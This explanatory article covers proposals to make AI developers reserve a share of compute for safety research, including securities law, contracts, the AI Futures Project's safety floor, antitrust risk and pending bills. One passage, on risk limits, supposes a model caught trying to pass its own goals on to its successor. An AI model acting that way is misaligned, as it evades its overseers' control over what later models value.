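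The safety accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. The 308-word document calls on developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

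A published figure doesn't by itself commit a company to anything. Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week in July, and it could report 3 percent next year without breaking a promise. Such figures are more useful when a company has also made a pledge and publishes them on a fixed schedule, because anyone can then see a shortfall or a missing report.

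### Filings with penalties for false statements

Dean and Larsen propose that companies first publish their compute breakdowns in the safety frameworks that SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires of large developers. The law forbids materially false statements about how a company follows its framework, and a company that breaks its framework can face a penalty. A developer that wrote a 20 percent share into its framework would therefore make that voluntary commitment legally binding.

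The duty would still be fairly weak. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's research compute cost about $8 billion in 2025, or roughly $900,000 an hour, so the maximum fine would equal the cost of little more than an hour. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could lower the promised share before falling short of it.

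CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes laws and bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that have much in common with SB 53. If these states also punish companies for breaking their published frameworks, a single compute commitment in a developer's framework could be binding in several states.

Dean and Larsen propose later moving the figures into financial disclosures or having a regulation require them directly. A listed company that misstates an important fact may face a case from the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from investors. Anthropic already names "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, so a figure for safety research would fit there.

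However, securities law protects investors, who can generally recover only the losses that a false statement caused. Some investors might prefer that safety research get 15 percent of compute instead of 20, since that leaves more chips for products. It is also easier to punish a company for a false report about last year's share than for a broken promise about next year's, because a company can honestly change its plans.

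### Contracts and charters

A contract can give someone outside the company a right to the compute. Suppose a developer agrees to supply a university with 10 million H100-hours a year and delivers only 6 million. The university could rent the other 4 million elsewhere and sue for the cost, which would be $12 million at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour.

Developers could also make contracts with each other. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, and lawmakers from New York and Illinois have asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties would verify, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Rivals would have good reason to watch each other. But they could also agree to relax terms that became expensive, and nobody outside the contract could stop them.

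A company could instead write the promised percentage of compute into its charter, which normally takes a shareholder vote to change. Shareholders could sue over a breach, but they may not want to, because they bear the cost of keeping the promise. Anthropic has used a similar approach for stock rather than compute. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval.

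### A legal minimum of 25 percent

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published the most detailed design for a legal minimum, also called a safety compute floor. Under its August 2026 proposal, developers might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, including training new models.

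The rule for customers would by itself require a large change. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, so the company would probably have to move many of its research chips to serving customers.

A developer could try to get around this rule by having an outside company generate training data on the "customer" chips and send it back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on data from their own customer service.

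The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030. The government would measure the capabilities of new models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow. In its projections, the group assumes that the safety research will advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities research would, so half of the effective effort on capabilities would come from the safety budget.

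Penalties also need to be large enough to deter companies from breaking their commitments. If a company with an $8 billion compute budget falls 5 percentage points short, it frees $400 million worth of compute for other uses, so a $1 million fine would do little to deter it. A law could require the company to make up the missing compute in the next quarter, plus extra, or let a regulator restrict its training until it had done so.

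### Why the safety research would be public

A regulator enforcing a 25 percent minimum in the usual way would have to decide which projects are safety research, even though companies know far more about their own work. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors instead check whether the work was published. By default, the company would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the safety compute.

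Requiring developers to publish what they discover using safety compute removes much of the incentive to disguise capabilities research as safety research. Suppose a developer uses safety compute to find a method that makes training 10 percent cheaper. It must publish the method, so its rivals get the same saving without paying for the research. A company looking for a private advantage would do better to use the 5 percent of compute whose results it can keep secret. Publication also lets outsiders notice when a "safety" project is plainly an attempt to build a better coding model.

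Some incentive would remain, because a developer may be the only company with the data or chips to use a published method, or may use the method for months before publishing it. The rule would therefore need a publication deadline, such as 30 days after an experiment ends.

Publication also has drawbacks for safety research. The best way to find out whether a safety technique works on a company's newest model is to test it with that model's training code and algorithms. If the company must publish that code and those algorithms, it may test the technique on an older or simpler system instead, and the results may not apply to the models that matter most. Some safety tests also become less useful once they are public, because their questions can end up in the training data of later models.

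The AI Futures Project proposes a compromise in which companies could withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions in individual cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any capabilities progress.

### Why start near 5 percent?

The AI Futures Project would begin with a low minimum, such as 5 percent of compute, because it thinks this amount would be tolerable even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities. Regulators could then change the publication rules until the compute produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25 percent. The group also recommends that government and companies run a pilot with a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent.

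A 5 percent minimum would not require a large increase in compute from Anthropic, since safety research probably used 3 to 4.5 percent of its total in the July week it reported on. But Anthropic would have to publish far more of that research. At this level, the minimum would mainly test the publication rule, and some companies might meet it by publishing research they were already doing.

### An audited minimum without publication

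The AI Futures Project also describes a version in which the research stays inside the company, and considers it competitive with publication. Outside auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights from that research in its best models.

The regulator would adjust the minimum according to the size of these gains. The group doesn't say whether larger gains should lower or raise it. Lowering it would limit the unwanted progress, while raising it would make up for compute that was not really helping safety.

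Safety researchers could then use production code without giving it to competitors. But auditors would again have to judge what counts as safety research, and put a value on ideas nobody had used yet. California is preparing for a larger auditing industry. AB 1405, a recently signed law, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

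### Why its authors would rather limit risk

The AI Futures Project regards compute shares as an imperfect substitute for directly limiting the risk of an existential disaster. Its preferred rule would keep that risk below a set level, such as 1 percent a month. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk at each company, and the regulator would combine their estimates.

One reason is that a constant compute share adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AIs can do more useful safety research.

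A risk limit would also reward specific precautions. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, it should withdraw that model until it has a solution. A compute share gives the company no reason to withdraw it. Under a risk limit, doing so would lower the company's estimated risk and might allow it to continue other work. The company would also benefit from choosing a safer design that costs more to run.

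The group acknowledges serious problems with this approach. The estimates depend on the assessors' judgement, and companies will press the assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute share is the same for everyone. Because the assessments cover only the near future, they may also give companies little reason to do long-term alignment research. A safety share is supposed to protect that research, so there is a case for keeping one even under a risk limit.

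### Compute for outside researchers

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. The company would then have less reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, since it would not control the experiments. The donations would also support researchers who can criticise the company without risking their jobs.

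Outside groups could use only part of a large minimum safety share. By Epoch AI's estimate, 25 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 436,000 H100-equivalents, far more than small organisations could use. Donated compute would probably work best as one part of the safety share, with developers also required to give recipients access to unreleased models.

A supplier can donate compute too. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $50 million a year in computing resources for research in the UK. At $3 per H100-hour, this would run about 1,900 H100s all year. That is a lot for universities but very little compared with the budgets of the large developers. Anthropic pays $50 million in little more than a day under its agreement with SpaceX.

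The pledge is for UK research, so its value for AI safety depends on which researchers get the chips. Nvidia made the pledge in dollars, so the amount of compute also depends on the price of GPU-hours. If that price rises 30 percent, the same money buys 23 percent fewer GPU-hours.

### Would a joint promise break antitrust law?

A developer may be reluctant to give up compute unless its rivals do the same, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In October 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight warned that a court could treat a joint slowdown of AI development as an agreement to restrict output. If the court saw restriction as the agreement's only purpose, it would rule the agreement illegal without weighing the benefits, and a safety motive probably wouldn't help. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the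 harm to competition.

The firm distinguishes between companies promising to slow down together and companies promising to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own development schedule. A shared minimum for safety compute is closer to joint investment. But the chips have to be taken from serving customers or from capabilities research (Gan models this choice), so a plaintiff could still call the minimum a limit on output.

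Customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation. A developer that sets its own safety share, or follows one set by law, therefore runs much less antitrust risk than developers that agree on a share among themselves.

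Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. They were fined about $1 billion. AI developers that all agreed on exactly 20 percent could face a similar accusation, so they should promise at least 20 percent and decide separately whether to do more.

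US officials doubt that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading developer that had a concern. The department can also review a planned collaboration in advance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more suspicious, and said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

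The same article recommends that companies define a collaboration narrowly and exchange little sensitive information. For a safety share, they could send their compute records to an auditor instead of to each other, because a detailed compute budget reveals much about a company's plans.

### Lost ground to rivals

In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff worries that careful developers will fall behind under voluntary rules. A national minimum would keep them from falling behind other US companies, but it would not protect them from Chinese rivals.

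The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies lead by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, since much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. The US could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if its lead became too small. This argument depends on uncertain estimates and on a government willing to change its policy in time. The publication rule could also help Chinese developers, which is partly why the group would limit the rule to safety research within the US.

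Others worry that regulation would hurt new American companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules on the pace of AI development would help rich, established firms, because small ones can't afford to comply. This is a good objection to expensive audits, but a weaker one to reserving a percentage of compute, which takes fewer chips from a smaller company. A law could also exempt small developers altogether. Anthropic's draft of a federal safety law, for instance, covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

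### Officials judging research

A regulator that decides which projects count as safety research could favour methods it understands or companies it likes. The publication rule reduces this power, because officials mostly check whether the work is public. But someone still has to rule on the exceptions, and a company could publish worthless research and receive full credit.

Outside auditors could make these decisions, but critics question their independence too. The American Conservative says the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

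### Rules held in reserve

In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but less evidence that this will cause a sudden acceleration or severe harm. It therefore says the government should wait until a danger threshold is reached before giving companies incentives to move people and compute elsewhere.

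The resources could go to safety research, but also to serving customers, building new applications or making society more resilient, for example through better defences against cyberattacks. The institute leaves open whether the government should try to influence the choice. In a shorter version of the argument, Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the disadvantages, especially if the government regulates badly.

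Publishing the share of compute that goes to safety research fits this view much better than setting a permanent 25 percent minimum. The institute wants companies to share information about the risks of automated research now, and it wants Congress to require some of this reporting. A small pilot might also fit if its published research proved useful in its own right.

### The law as of December 2026

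No law appears to require AI developers to give safety research a minimum share of their compute. Among the large developers, only OpenAI is known to have promised such a share.

California state senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act comes closest to making such a commitment binding. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and accept independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW doesn't give the percentage or specify whether it applies to compute, money or staff. The choice of measure would matter as much as the percentage, because a third of research spending could amount to only a sixth of all compute.

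KALW's headline says that Becker was going to introduce the bill, but the article's text says that he already had. The headline is probably right, because on the same day the chair of an Assembly committee promised a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session" (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The other main proposals would regulate different things:

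| Proposal | Main requirements | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, California | A percentage of research for safety, public reports, verification | Yes, percentage not reported |
| Governor Newsom's recommendations, California | Independent testing, emergency shutdowns, possible limits on AI that designs its successor | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Risk plans, incident reports, outside reviews | None reported |
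| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Ways to suspend or shut down advanced AI | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Risk tests, safety plans, outside evaluators | None reported |
| Proposal under discussion in the US Senate | Proof of reasonable precautions, government auditors | None reported |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes both House bills, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) covers the Senate talks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. If Congress added a required share of compute for safety research to such a law, it could set much larger penalties than California's $1 million.

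A federal law could also cancel a state minimum. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft package behind the FRONTIER Act would block state laws on how companies build AI models. The block would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and state rules on the use of AI would stay in place. A minimum for research compute governs what a developer does before it releases a model, so the package would probably block it.

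Any federal minimum would also face a possible veto from President Trump, who rejects new AI regulation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass in the new Congress. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he expects would be hard to get without weakening the bill.
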